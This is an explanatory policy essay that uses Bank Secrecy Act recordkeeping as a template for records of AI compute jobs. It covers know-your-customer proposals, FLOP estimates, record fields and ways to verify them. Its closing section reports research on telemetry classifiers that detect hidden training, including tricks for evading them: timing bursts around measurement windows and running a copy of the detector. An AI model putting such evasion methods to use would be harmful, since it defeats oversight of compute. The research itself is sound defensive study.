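# Bank Secrecy Act recordkeeping as a model for the records compute operators keep

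## The Bank Secrecy Act and the proposal to apply its model to compute operators

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) is a 1970 US law, since amended many times, that requires banks and other financial institutions to keep records of their customers and transactions and to report some of them to the government. The institutions hold the records, usually for five years, and examiners and investigators can ask to see them. Some researchers now propose similar duties for compute operators, the companies that run large clusters of AI chips, whether they rent the chips out or use them in-house. An investigator could then find out who ran a large computing job, when, and on how many chips, much as one can now trace a wire transfer. Egan and Heim (2023) worked out the idea in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

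### Why Congress passed the Act, and who runs it

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act on October 26, 1970. People had been walking into banks with bags full of cash of doubtful origin, according to *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2025), a chapter of the staff manual of the IRS, the US tax agency. Congress also suspected that US citizens were hiding illegal activity behind other countries' bank secrecy laws. To create a paper trail, the Act required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people conducting transactions, and keep appropriate records.

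Congress gave the Secretary of the Treasury broad discretion to define which businesses the law covers and what records they must keep, and successive Secretaries have used it freely. By 2013 the rules covered card clubs, dealers in precious metals, non-bank mortgage lenders and virtual currency exchanges. They also cover money services businesses (MSBs), non-bank firms such as money transmitters, currency exchangers and sellers of money orders.

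All the record rules rest on a single sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations. In *Determination by the Secretary* (2010), section 1010.401 of the BSA rules, the Secretary determines that the records have "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". The section gives no evidence for this and no measure of usefulness. The finding still matters because the 1970 statute ties the Secretary's power to demand bank records to a finding of this kind.

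The drafters of a compute rule would want an equivalent finding, but it would be harder to write. Bank records help investigators with offenses that existed long before the records did, such as tax evasion and fraud. Training a large AI model is not an offense. The nearest counterparts to those offenses are breaches of export controls and of any safety duties lawmakers may later impose on large models. Drafters who cannot name the investigations the records would support will have trouble deciding which details to require.

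The Treasury has primary responsibility for the Act, and the Secretary has delegated its administration to the director of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. FinCEN writes the rules, but other agencies carry out the inspections. Federal bank supervisors examine banks, and the IRS examines MSBs and most other institutions that have no bank supervisor. FinCEN retains the power to impose civil penalties, except those involving reports of foreign accounts, so an IRS examiner who finds records missing refers the case to FinCEN. Compute operators have no equivalent of a bank supervisor, which already visits banks regularly for other reasons.

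### Records and reports

The Act imposes two kinds of duty, reporting and recordkeeping. Under a reporting duty, a bank must file a report when a certain event occurs. If a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank sends FinCEN a currency transaction report, even if nothing looks wrong. If the activity looks suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report, a duty that Congress added in the 1990s. Under a recordkeeping duty, the bank records set details and keeps them, and the government sees them only if someone with authority asks. A money services business, for example, must keep a current list of its agents and give it to a law enforcement agency on request.

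The regulations keep the recordkeeping and reporting rules apart. FinCEN (2010) rearranged the regulations by industry, with a general part numbered 1010 and separate parts for banks (1020), MSBs (1022) and others. Within the general part, the reporting rules have section numbers in the 300s and the recordkeeping rules have numbers in the 400s. Each group also has its own finding of usefulness. The one for reports is in section 1010.301, just above the Code of Federal Regulations' *Filing of reports* (2011), and it repeats the one for records in section 1010.401. The Treasury can also issue a geographic targeting order, which puts extra recordkeeping duties, reporting duties or both on businesses in a particular area. A lawmaker can therefore copy the recordkeeping rules without the reporting rules, and the following sections examine the recordkeeping rules as a template for compute.

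There are good reasons to start with recordkeeping rather than reporting. By the 1990s banks were filing millions of currency transaction reports, mostly on legitimate business. According to the IRS, Congress told the Treasury to research how the reports were being used, then turned to exemptions to reduce their number. If firms keep records instead, the agency avoids receiving so many reports, though the firms still have to store the records. Recordkeeping also helps protect commercial secrets such as the scale and timing of a training run, because a record that stays with the compute operator adds nothing to a central government file that a spy or a rival might get into.

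The drawback is that nobody reads the records until afterwards, so they can't be used to catch a dangerous project while it is still running.

### What a compute operator sells

A compute operator in the cloud business sells time on machines. The relevant machines here are accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). A cluster is a large group of accelerators on a fast shared network, which lets thousands of them work on one problem. The operator allocates part of the cluster to a customer or to one of its own teams, and that user runs a compute job, which is a piece of work from start to stop. The job may be a training run, in which a model learns from data, or inference, in which a finished model answers requests. Some customers are resellers, who rent capacity from the operator and supply it to customers of their own.

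The usual measure of a job's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The abbreviation has a confusing twin. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed of a chip, whereas a count of FLOP is the total amount of calculation in a job, rather as a car has a speed and a journey has a length. The two are linked as follows:

total FLOP = number of chips × hours × 3,600 × FLOP/s per chip × share of top speed achieved

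Suppose a developer rents 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and each can perform 10^15 operations a second. The job would use about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, or about 3.1 × 10^25 at 40 percent of full speed. Chips rarely run at full speed, so a total calculated from chip-hours and top speed alone is an upper limit.

The sum matters because cloud companies already have most of the figures it requires. They bill by the chip-hour and know which chip they rented out. Egan and Heim's whole scheme depends on a provider being able to work out a customer's running total without looking at the customer's code or data, which is probably possible for rented compute. But a company that trains models on its own chips sends no invoices, so it would have to take the same figures from its internal scheduling system. A chip-hour total also shows how much calculation someone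 did, but little about what it was for.

### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim set out to close a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips by the hour. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). US cloud providers also had no obligation to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute.

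Members of Congress proposed a blunter remedy in July 2023, a bill to ban all remote use of controlled chips by users in China. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected US cloud companies and chipmakers to lose market share while China turned to its own chips or other suppliers. They also noted that an exported chip can't be recovered and its new owner can pool it with others, whereas a cloud provider keeps the chips it rents out and can cut off access at any moment. A provider could therefore serve small users and refuse the few large ones that matter, provided it knew who they were.

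This is a good argument for controlling access, but it applies only until a training run ends. After that, the customer can leave with the trained model, and cutting off access to the chips achieves nothing. The flexibility that Egan and Heim value therefore depends on somebody noticing a problem before the run ends.

Their second aim, beyond China, was for the government to know which companies were training the most capable models, partly because such models might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and partly because officials knew too little about the industry to regulate it well.

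Egan and Heim's remedy was know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the banking practice of establishing who a client is before doing business with them. Microsoft had already called for something similar in May 2023, and Egan and Heim added a trigger and a list of duties. The trigger was a threshold of total FLOP, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then the current generation of models. That would have covered a handful of models at the time, and they wanted government and industry to review the figure regularly. Providers would track each customer's accumulated chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having gone through the checks would lose access.

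Above the threshold, the provider would identify the company and the people who ultimately own it, ask what the compute was for, watch for changes in use, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to stop serving a customer who broke the rules.

Egan and Heim also drew on the BSA's failures. They note that from 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements and few institutions complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply and customers grew more evasive. They concluded that a compute regulator should show early that it is willing to impose penalties that hurt. The other failure was structuring, in which customers split transactions to stay under a reporting threshold. Egan and Heim expected AI developers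 to try the same with training runs. Enforcement would in some ways be harder than in banking, since officials would know far less about the technology than the companies they were inspecting.

Egan and Heim acknowledged that a provider would struggle to check a customer's stated purpose, because training and inference both use a great deal of compute and some cloud services are designed so that the provider cannot see the customer's data. They suggested inferring the purpose from outward features such as the type of cluster, how its chips are networked and the number of chip-hours, but left open how reliable such inferences would be.

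The proposal covers recordkeeping only briefly. Its summary of banks' duties under the BSA lists customer identification, risk assessment, extra checks on risky customers, beneficial ownership, monitoring and suspicious activity reports, but omits recordkeeping, which was part of the original 1970 law. Egan and Heim drew mostly on a later addition to the law, the formal customer identification programs that followed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Their list of possible duties for compute providers does end with one line on recordkeeping. Providers would keep records "on the provision or denial of above-threshold compute", for use in investigations or to show compliance.

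That line leaves nearly everything to the drafter, including which details of a job to record, how long to keep the records, who may ask for them, and by what procedure. The proposal mentions companies that use their own chips only as a possibility for further research. Inference is outside the proposal's scope, though a record of chips and hours would cover it as easily as training.

The "above-threshold" condition is also difficult to apply, because a provider must already be counting a customer's compute to know when the customer crosses the threshold. It therefore needs some record of customers below the threshold as well, and an investigator looking for a split training run would need those smaller entries. Banks add up cash transactions over a single day, but Egan and Heim do not specify a period for adding up compute. Over a long enough period, an ordinary business customer might cross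 the threshold without ever running a large job.

### US law in December 2026

The policies that Egan and Heim addressed have since changed, mostly without requiring the records they proposed. They had suggested building on a 2021 executive order that told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify and record who opens accounts. The department proposed a rule for foreign customers in January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), but no final version appears to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

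As of December 2026, compute operators seem to have no general federal duty to verify their customers or keep a set record of each job. The export gap has changed, however. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That rule applies to a particular class of customer, and operators will need to know who their customers' parent companies are to comply.

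Congress has been considering broader powers. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips directly, according to the law-firm note *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) was still urging the bill's passage in June. A newer bill, the U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the IANS news agency report *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports would be voluntary and based on suspicion, whereas the BSA requires banks to keep records whether or not they suspect anything.

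## What banks and money services businesses must record about transactions

For a large transfer, a US bank must record who paid, how much, when, and which bank was to receive the money. For almost everything else that passes through a customer's account, it must keep less detailed records, mostly statements and copies of checks. Money services businesses have their own versions of these rules, which differ according to the service they sell.

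### The record of a funds transfer

Banks and money services businesses must keep the detailed record for funds transfers of $3,000 or more. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers but withdrew the proposal in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

A funds transfer is a chain of instructions. The eCFR's *General Provisions*, part 1010 of the BSA rules in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations, defines the parties and instructions involved. The customer who starts the transfer is the originator, and the instruction they give their bank is a payment order. It must be for a fixed or determinable sum, and its only condition can be the time of payment. The originator's bank may send its own payment order to an intermediary bank, which sends another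 to the bank of the beneficiary, the person due to receive the money. The transfer is complete when the beneficiary's bank accepts the last order.

FinCEN has advised banks that the definition of a funds transfer covers more than wires, including orders customers give in person or by telephone and transfers between two customers of the same bank. The definition excludes payments through cash machines, store card terminals and automated clearinghouses, the batch systems that handle payroll deposits and regular bills. Most everyday electronic payments therefore require no transfer record, whatever their size.

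The contents of the record are in section 1020.410(a), in the eCFR's *Records to be made and retained by banks*. For each payment order it accepts, the originator's bank must obtain and keep:

- the originator's name and address
- the amount
- the execution date, which is normally the day the bank receives the order
- any payment instructions that came with the order
- the identity of the beneficiary's bank
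- as many of these as came with the order: the beneficiary's name and address, account number, and any other specific identifier

The last requirement is weaker than the others. A bank must record the originator's name, but it can lawfully omit the beneficiary's name if its customer supplied only an account number. This is probably sensible, because the originator's bank deals with the originator and can refuse the order until it has the details. It may never have heard of the beneficiary, whose own bank should know who they are.

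Intermediary and beneficiary's banks have to record less. Each must keep the original, a copy or an electronic record of the payment order it accepts, but neither has to find information the order lacks. Their records are only as complete as the order they receive from the previous bank, so a separate provision, the Travel Rule, requires some details to pass from each bank to the next. Orders from abroad can still arrive incomplete, and FinCEN has told US banks that they need not contact a foreign bank for missing information about its customer.

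If the originator or beneficiary is not an established customer, the bank must also record identification details and keep some extra evidence of the payment. For example, when such an originator orders a transfer by telephone or online, the bank keeps a record of how they paid, such as a check or credit card transaction.

### Accounts, loans and transfers abroad

Section 1020.410(c) of the eCFR requires less detail. A bank must keep each statement, ledger card or other record that shows the transactions on a deposit account. The section sets no minimum amount and does not exclude card or clearinghouse payments, so a $4 coffee and a monthly salary both appear. It does not prescribe what each entry must contain.

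For transactions over $100, the bank must generally also keep the items that support the account entries. These include checks drawn on the bank, other debits to a customer's account, and deposit slips, which must show how much of the deposit was cash. For a wire deposit, the bank keeps an equivalent record. The bank copies both sides of paper items, unless the back is blank or has only standard printing. Payroll, dividend, pension and some other routine checks are exempt if the account they are drawn on is likely to average at least 100 of them a month.

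For checking accounts, a bank must also keep whatever ordinary business records it would need to reconstruct the account and to trace a deposited check of more than $100 through its domestic processing system. Here the regulators specified a result, rather than a list of records as above, and left each bank to work out which records would achieve it. This kind of rule holds up better than a list when technology changes, but compliance is harder to examine, because a bank may not discover that its records fall short until somebody tries to reconstruct an account from them.

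Banks keep a complete but sparse ledger of each account and add a fuller record for large transfers. Cloud providers could do much the same, since their billing systems already resemble the ledger. Using these two layers might avoid the counting problem in Egan and Heim's above-threshold records.

Section 1010.410(a) of the eCFR requires financial institutions generally, including MSBs that lend, to keep a record of each extension of credit over $10,000 unless real estate secures it. The record must include the borrower's name and address, the amount, the date, and the "nature or purpose" of the credit.

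Transfers of more than $10,000 across the US border fall under several overlapping provisions. If a bank customer sends $15,000 to a supplier in Germany, the bank keeps the ordinary transfer record because the amount exceeds $3,000. It also keeps a record of each instruction it received or gave about the transfer, any item it sent abroad (such as a check), a record of the transfer itself, and the entry on the customer's statement. One good file can probably satisfy most of these provisions, because the rules let institutions rely on records they make in the ordinary course of business and require a new record only when they would otherwise have none. The overlap looks like the result of decades of amendment, and drafters writing new rules for compute would have no reason to reproduce it.

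Under the foreign-transfer rules, institutions must record instructions even for transactions that the customer later cancels, if they normally make a record of them. This rule may be worth copying for compute, because an unfulfilled request may interest an investigator as much as a completed job. Egan and Heim similarly wanted providers to keep records when they refuse compute to a customer.

### How the rules for money services businesses differ

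Money transmitters, which send money for customers who often have no account with them, follow the rule for non-bank financial institutions in section 1010.410(e) of the eCFR. The rule uses "transmittor" for the originator and "recipient" for the beneficiary, but the $3,000 threshold is the same as for banks and the list of required records is almost identical. The only addition is any form about the transfer that the person placing the order completed or signed. When a customer pays cash in person, that form may be the best evidence of who placed the order.

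The requirements for banks and money transmitters differ more below $3,000. If a bank customer wires $2,900, the bank needs no transfer record, but the payment still appears on the account statement and the bank keeps a record of the debit. Both of these records depend on the customer having an account. If somebody sends $2,900 in cash through a money transmitter, section 1010.410(e) requires no record, and the section that requires banks to keep statements does not apply to transmitters.

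Section 1010.415 covers cash sales of money orders, traveler's checks, cashier's checks and bank checks by both banks and MSBs. An institution may not sell these for $3,000 or more in cash unless it keeps the required records, which cover purchases from $3,000 to $10,000. Congress called for the rule in 1988. The Treasury Department explained in a 1994 notice that the rule was meant to deter and detect people who avoided cash reports by buying several instruments for less than $10,000 each. At first, institutions had to enter these sales in a chronological log for each calendar month, according to *Thrift Bulletin 6-4* from the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former regulator of savings institutions. The current rule requires the same kind of information but not the log.

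If the buyer has a deposit account with the seller, the seller must record the buyer's name, the date, and the type, serial number and dollar amount of each instrument. A buyer without an account must also give an address, a date of birth and a Social Security number (or, for a foreigner without one, an alien identification number). The same rule applies to banks and to shops that sell money orders, but a shop will usually have to collect the additional information because its customers seldom have deposit accounts there.

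Neither version includes the payee, who may not be known at the time of sale because the buyer can fill in the name later. The serial number partly makes up for this. An investigator who finds a cashed money order can use the number to look for the sale, and one who starts from the sale can look for the cashed instrument, which will show who received the money. Until the seller's record is matched to the cashed instrument, it is not much use for following the money.

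Dealers in foreign exchange face the strictest rules in some respects. Section 1022.410 of the eCFR requires them to record each exchange of more than $1,000, a third of the threshold for transfers. The record must include the customer's name and address, the date and amount, and the name, country and total of each foreign currency. It must also include a passport or taxpayer number, unless the transaction was made by mail or common carrier.

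The dealer must also keep its daily work records, however small the transaction, including any sales slips needed to reconstruct its dealings with customers and foreign banks. It must keep its own bank statements and a set of books good enough to produce an accurate balance sheet. Banks that change money as a sideline are exempt from the whole section, so a $1,200 exchange can require a passport number at an airport kiosk but not, under this section, at a bank branch.

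For prepaid cards and similar products, regulators again defined the requirement by its result. The provider must keep access to the ordinary business records needed to reconstruct activations, loads, purchases, withdrawals and transfers. These records resemble a bank's account records more than anything a money transmitter keeps, presumably because a prepaid card works much like a small account.

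### A $5,000 wire through three banks

Suppose Ellen Marsh, who lives in Cleveland, owes $5,000 to Harlow Tools, a machinery dealer in Tucson. On March 2 she tells her bank, Bank A, to wire the money to Harlow's account at Bank C. She gives Harlow's name and account number but no address, and adds the reference "invoice 118". Bank A has no direct relationship with Bank C, so it sends the payment through Bank B, where it has an account. Bank B pays Bank C, which credits Harlow's account.

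Payment instructions and the money can take different routes. The FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, explains that the SWIFT network, for example, carries payment messages between banks, while the money moves through accounts that banks hold with one another or through settlement systems such as Fedwire. In the simple case here, each bank receives a payment order and has an entry in its own accounts.

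| | Bank A (originator's bank) | Bank B (intermediary) | Bank C (beneficiary's bank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer record | Marsh's name and address; $5,000; March 2; "invoice 118"; Bank C as the destination; Harlow's name and account number | The payment order from Bank A | The payment order from Bank B |
| Account records | Marsh's statement and a record of the $5,000 debit | The statement of Bank A's account | Harlow's statement and a record of the wire deposit |
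| Customer in this transfer | Marsh | Bank A | Harlow |

Under the Travel Rule, the orders that reach Banks B and C should carry Marsh's name, address and account number, the amount and date, the name or number of Bank A, and the details of Harlow that Marsh supplied. An investigator can start from either end. One looking into Harlow would go to Bank C, find Marsh and Bank A identified on the order, and go straight to Bank A without stopping at Bank B. If Marsh had given only an account number for Harlow, Bank A's record would lack Harlow's name, but Bank C could supply it from its own files.

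Bank A must keep "Invoice 118" because it was part of the payment instructions that came with the order, but the rules don't require it to pass payment instructions on with the payment. The reference may well reach Bank C in practice, since Harlow needs it to match the payment to a sale. Still, the recordkeeping rules allow the only hint of what the money was for to stay at Bank A.

The records required depend on the amount sent and the number of banks involved. If Marsh had sent $2,900, none of the banks would have to keep a transfer record. Banks A and C would still have to keep the entries on their customers' accounts, but Bank B's statement would show only a payment by Bank A and would not name Marsh or Harlow. If Marsh and Harlow both used Bank A, the transfer record would still be required, but Bank A would hold all of it.

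### Payments without purposes

None of the three banks has to know what Marsh bought. Most of the details they must record, such as the amount, the destination and the account to debit, are ones a bank needs anyway to make a payment. If Bank A sends the wrong amount, a customer or another bank will probably complain, so its record of the amount is likely to be accurate even if nobody at the bank cares about the BSA.

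A statement of purpose would have no such check. Marsh could write "machinery" or "consulting", and the wire would go through either way. But lenders often want to know what a loan is for before they make it, which may be why the loan record includes the "nature or purpose" of the credit. The word "or" still gives the lender some latitude. On a plain reading, "unsecured business loan" would be enough, because it describes the nature of the credit.

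The compute equivalents of amount and date are the number of chips a customer used and the hours of use. The operator needs both to allocate machines and bill the customer. The purpose would be something like "training a language model". Egan and Heim's proposal includes a question about purpose, so in this respect it resembles the loan record more than the wire record.

Leaving out the purpose of a transaction hinders a bank investigator less than it would hinder a compute investigator, because a wire has a payee. An investigator who wants to know what Marsh bought can ask Harlow. When a developer rents 10,000 chips for three months, the operator's record leads back to the developer, who may be the person under investigation and is often the only party who knows what the job produced.

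### Several records of one payment

Banks A, B and C each keep their own record, so Marsh can't erase the payment by getting a friend at Bank A to delete a file. Bank A can't easily alter its record either, because it would no longer match the others. An investigator who suspects one bank can check the records at another.

The three records are not independent evidence of Marsh's identity, however, because Banks B and C know about her only from Bank A's message. If she opened her account under a false name and Bank A failed to notice, all three files will contain the false name. The records corroborate each other much better on the amount and date, because each bank moved money through its own books. By definition, the sender of a payment order reimburses the bank that receives it, so Bank B has a financial reason to check that Bank A paid it $5,000 but no comparable reason to check Marsh's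 address.

Renting compute produces fewer records of this kind. If a developer rents directly from an operator, the operator may hold the only detailed record of the job outside the developer's own files. A reseller would hold another if the rule covered resellers. If the developer pays a $20 million cloud bill by wire, each bank that handles the transfer also keeps a record. Those bank records would show an investigator that a large purchase took place and roughly when, but not which chips the developer used or for how long.

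A company that trains a model on its own chips makes no rental payment for the job, so its banks have no such payment to record. They may have records of its payments for the chips and the electricity, which may be years apart, but the only detailed account of the job will be the company's own.

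## How to write an equivalent record for a compute job

Compute operators already have invoices, scheduling logs and machine measurements that would supply most of a job record. A drafter could let operators rely on these ordinary business records, as section 1010.430(b) of the BSA rules lets banks do (eCFR, *Nature of records and retention period*, 2010). Operators would then create new records only for information the existing ones lack.

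### What operators already collect

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews and privacy policies to find out what data large and small compute providers collect about their customers. They sorted the data into five categories and judged how easily a customer could falsify each. They use "node" to mean a single computer in a cluster, often with several accelerators.

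| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Potentially, much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | By changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
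| Node | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | By changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

An investigator would most want to know who the customer was and what the job contained, but those are the facts an operator is least able to vouch for. The billing data are the most reliable because the operator counts the machines and hours itself.

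These judgments are about dishonest customers, but a dishonest operator can edit its own billing database. A company that trains models on its own chips is both customer and operator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts such on-premises computing as a gap in any scheme that relies on cloud billing records. Internal scheduling logs could fill the gap. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has released one set covering 880,000 jobs over six months of 2023, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). The principle in section 1010.430(b) would therefore probably work for in-house compute too, although the logs will be in whatever format suited the engineers.

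### The record, field by field

A job record could have eight fields. Four of them have some counterpart in a payment order.

| Field | Counterpart in a payment order | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Originator's name and address | Account file |
| Hardware type, number of chips and how they are networked | None | Order or scheduling log |
| Start and stop | Execution date | Scheduling log |
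| Site | None | Operator's equipment inventory |
| Accelerator-hours | Amount | Invoice or scheduling log |
| Estimated FLOP | None | Operator's calculation |
| Declared purpose | Payment instructions, if any | Customer's statement |
| Linked earlier jobs | None | Customer's statement, storage and transfer logs |

An examiner needs to know the site to compare jobs with electricity use, which the utility meters building by building. Only the last two fields clearly require something new from the customer.

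A job's start and stop times are hard to establish because an invoice covers an allocation of machines, which can contain hundreds of jobs. Heim and colleagues report that providers bill some nodes on demand, by the second or the hour, and reserve others for days or months. A customer who reserves 10,000 chips for three months could use them for one large training run, a series of small ones, or running a finished model for the public, and the bill would be the same. Unless the operator also runs the scheduling software, it can vouch only for the start and stop times of the whole allocation.

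The operator should probably record the allocation and have the customer declare how it divided the allocation into jobs. The hours for the declared jobs, plus idle time, would have to add up to the hours on the invoice. The operator could check this without looking at anybody's code.

Heim and colleagues describe two methods for estimating FLOP. The theoretical method converts chip-hours into FLOP using an assumed utilization (the share of top speed achieved), so it requires only billing data. The empirical method replaces that assumption with measurements, such as readings from the chips' own activity counters. Both give an upper limit for any single piece of work, since some of the operations may have gone into other work.

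The record has to include the figures behind its estimate of the job's compute. In an example from Heim and colleagues, a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. Those numbers imply a top speed of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. Nvidia lists nearly 10^15 for the fastest H100 at 16-bit precision, the number format common in AI training, and at that speed about 38,000 chips would be enough. One careful person's estimate for a job can therefore be more than 50 percent higher than another's. A regulator could prevent this by publishing one official speed for each model of chip.

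Heim and colleagues want operators to record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a developer who splits a training run among several operators may never reach a threshold with any one of them.

The customer should choose the job's purpose from a short list. Heim and colleagues divide AI work into design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning a trained model on a smaller data set) and deployment. A drafter could add a category for work unrelated to AI, such as weather simulation. With free text, a customer could write "research" every time and never be wrong, but if a customer chose "deployment" for a training run, somebody might be able to prove that the entry was false.

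The last field, linked earlier jobs, is needed because a developer can split a model's training across several jobs. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a file that holds the model's current state, which a later job can load to continue training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on tamper-resistant hardware for monitoring AI chips, describes a developer who declares successive stages of one large training run as unrelated runs. Each record would be accurate apart from the missing link, but none would show the total compute used to train the model.

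Operators have some evidence of their own, because they meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster and sometimes bill for it. A large file that one job writes and the next job reads will leave a trace, but an ambiguous one, since a checkpoint from another operator's cluster looks much like a data set or model that the customer downloaded from the internet. The field should also have room for downloaded models, since many developers start from a model that somebody else trained and published.

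### Where a job stops resembling a payment

A payment order is for a fixed or determinable sum, so a bank can complete its record when it accepts the order. Nobody knows the final size of a training run when it starts, because developers stop runs that go badly and extend those that go well. If the rule required a record only on completion, an operator could be three months into its largest job ever and have no record to show an investigator. The operator could instead open the record with the capacity the customer reserved, add each billing month's hours when the month ends, and close the record when the job ends.

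The next step is to decide when a job has ended. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that keep thousands of accelerators near full power for days or months, with sudden interruptions. A facility's power can drop within seconds towards an idle level of 20 to 25 percent and recover just as fast. If every restart counted as a new job, a run restarted 50 times would become 51 small records. If only the customer could declare a job finished, unrelated work might end up in one record. A better test is probably whether the new work continues from the saved state of the old, however long the gap, but the operator would have to learn that from the customer.

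The lack of a counterparty matters more. Marsh's wire to Harlow left matching records at three banks, but a compute job has no equivalent of Bank C to keep its own record. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, mostly for checking compliance with treaties between countries that don't trust each other.

One way to expose missing job records is to require the operator to account for all of its computing capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it has not trained a very large model. The developer accounts for every workload in its data centers and shows that the total matches their full capacity. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million accelerator-hours in 30 days, and the operator has to assign each hour to a job, maintenance or idle time. If it deletes a job, it must invent another use for those hours. This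 works only if the examiner knows how many chips the operator has, because the totals would still match if the operator left out a whole cluster and its jobs.

A stronger check is to run some of the work again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that secured chips re-run declared work to check the declared result, while power meters and other sensors show whether all the declared work adds up to the expected total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly combines a registry of workloads with partial re-running in a data center that both sides trust. A re-run is the closest equivalent to a second bank's record of a wire transfer, but it requires the developer's code and data. Bank examiners need nothing so sensitive to confirm a transfer, and a domestic recordkeeping rule could hardly require re-runs routinely.

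Inference for paying users does have counterparties. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that each request to a commercial model produces a usage record with the number of tokens (small units of text) the model read and wrote. The provider sends this record to the caller, uses it for billing and keeps a copy. A company that declares a month of inference should therefore have token counts roughly in line with its accelerator-hours, and its customers should have matching bills. This check doesn't work for inference that a company runs for its own use, such as generating training data.

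Finally, the operator usually cannot see what a job contains. Marsh's bank did not know what she bought either, but it could have asked to see the invoice. A cloud operator's terms usually bar its staff from looking at customer data except to keep the cluster healthy or when the law compels them. With confidential computing, code and data sit in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of processors such as the H100 that even the machine's owner cannot read. The same hardware could let a customer prove a chosen fact about a job, such as that it did not use a certain data set, without revealing the rest, but Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use.

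When a job is sealed off, the operator can still see how many chips the customer has and for how long, so it can record the job's size. The job's purpose and its links to earlier jobs are harder to record.

### Checking whether a job is training or inference

A customer who wants to hide a training run could record it as "deployment," but training and inference leave different physical traces. In both, the software runs data through the model. In training, it also works backward to find how each of the model's internal numbers should change, then updates them. Heim and colleagues reported that earlier classifiers, programs that sort jobs by their measurements, had reached 95 percent accuracy at recognizing types of AI model. They warned that researchers had produced most of the test data under controlled conditions, and that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if a mistake meant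 reporting an innocent customer.

Several experiments in 2026 added a customer or operator who cheats. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements every second that Nvidia chips supply as standard, including power, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models, ranging from laptop to data center chips. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, but it labeled about 3 percent of the half-minute stretches without training as training. This error rate is less of a concern for a long job, because a 30-day run contains 86,400 such stretches and an operator can look at the proportion labeled as training, provided the errors are scattered and not caused by something peculiar to that customer's software.

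Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier with 20 families of tricks. The best tricks relied on knowing how the classifier worked. One trained in four-second bursts that straddled two five-second measuring windows, so neither window was mostly training. Another ran a copy of the classifier and switched to different work whenever the copy began to detect training. Such tricks evaded the classifier up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on other tricks of the same kind, the classifier caught unfamiliar ones 43 to 87 percent of the time. It caught disguised training at least 99.6 percent of the time when the training ran across several chips, because communication between the chips also revealed it. This is encouraging, since the jobs that matter use thousands of chips, though the largest test used eight.

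These readings are useful when an operator checks a customer, because the customer doesn't control the machine that reports them. But an operator that wants to hide its own training can forge them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would then depend on tamper-resistant hardware, which would have to protect the readings at every step from the chip to the inspector.

An inspector could measure electricity from outside instead of relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data. The best clue was the drop in power during the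 update at the end of each training step, when the chip waits on its memory.

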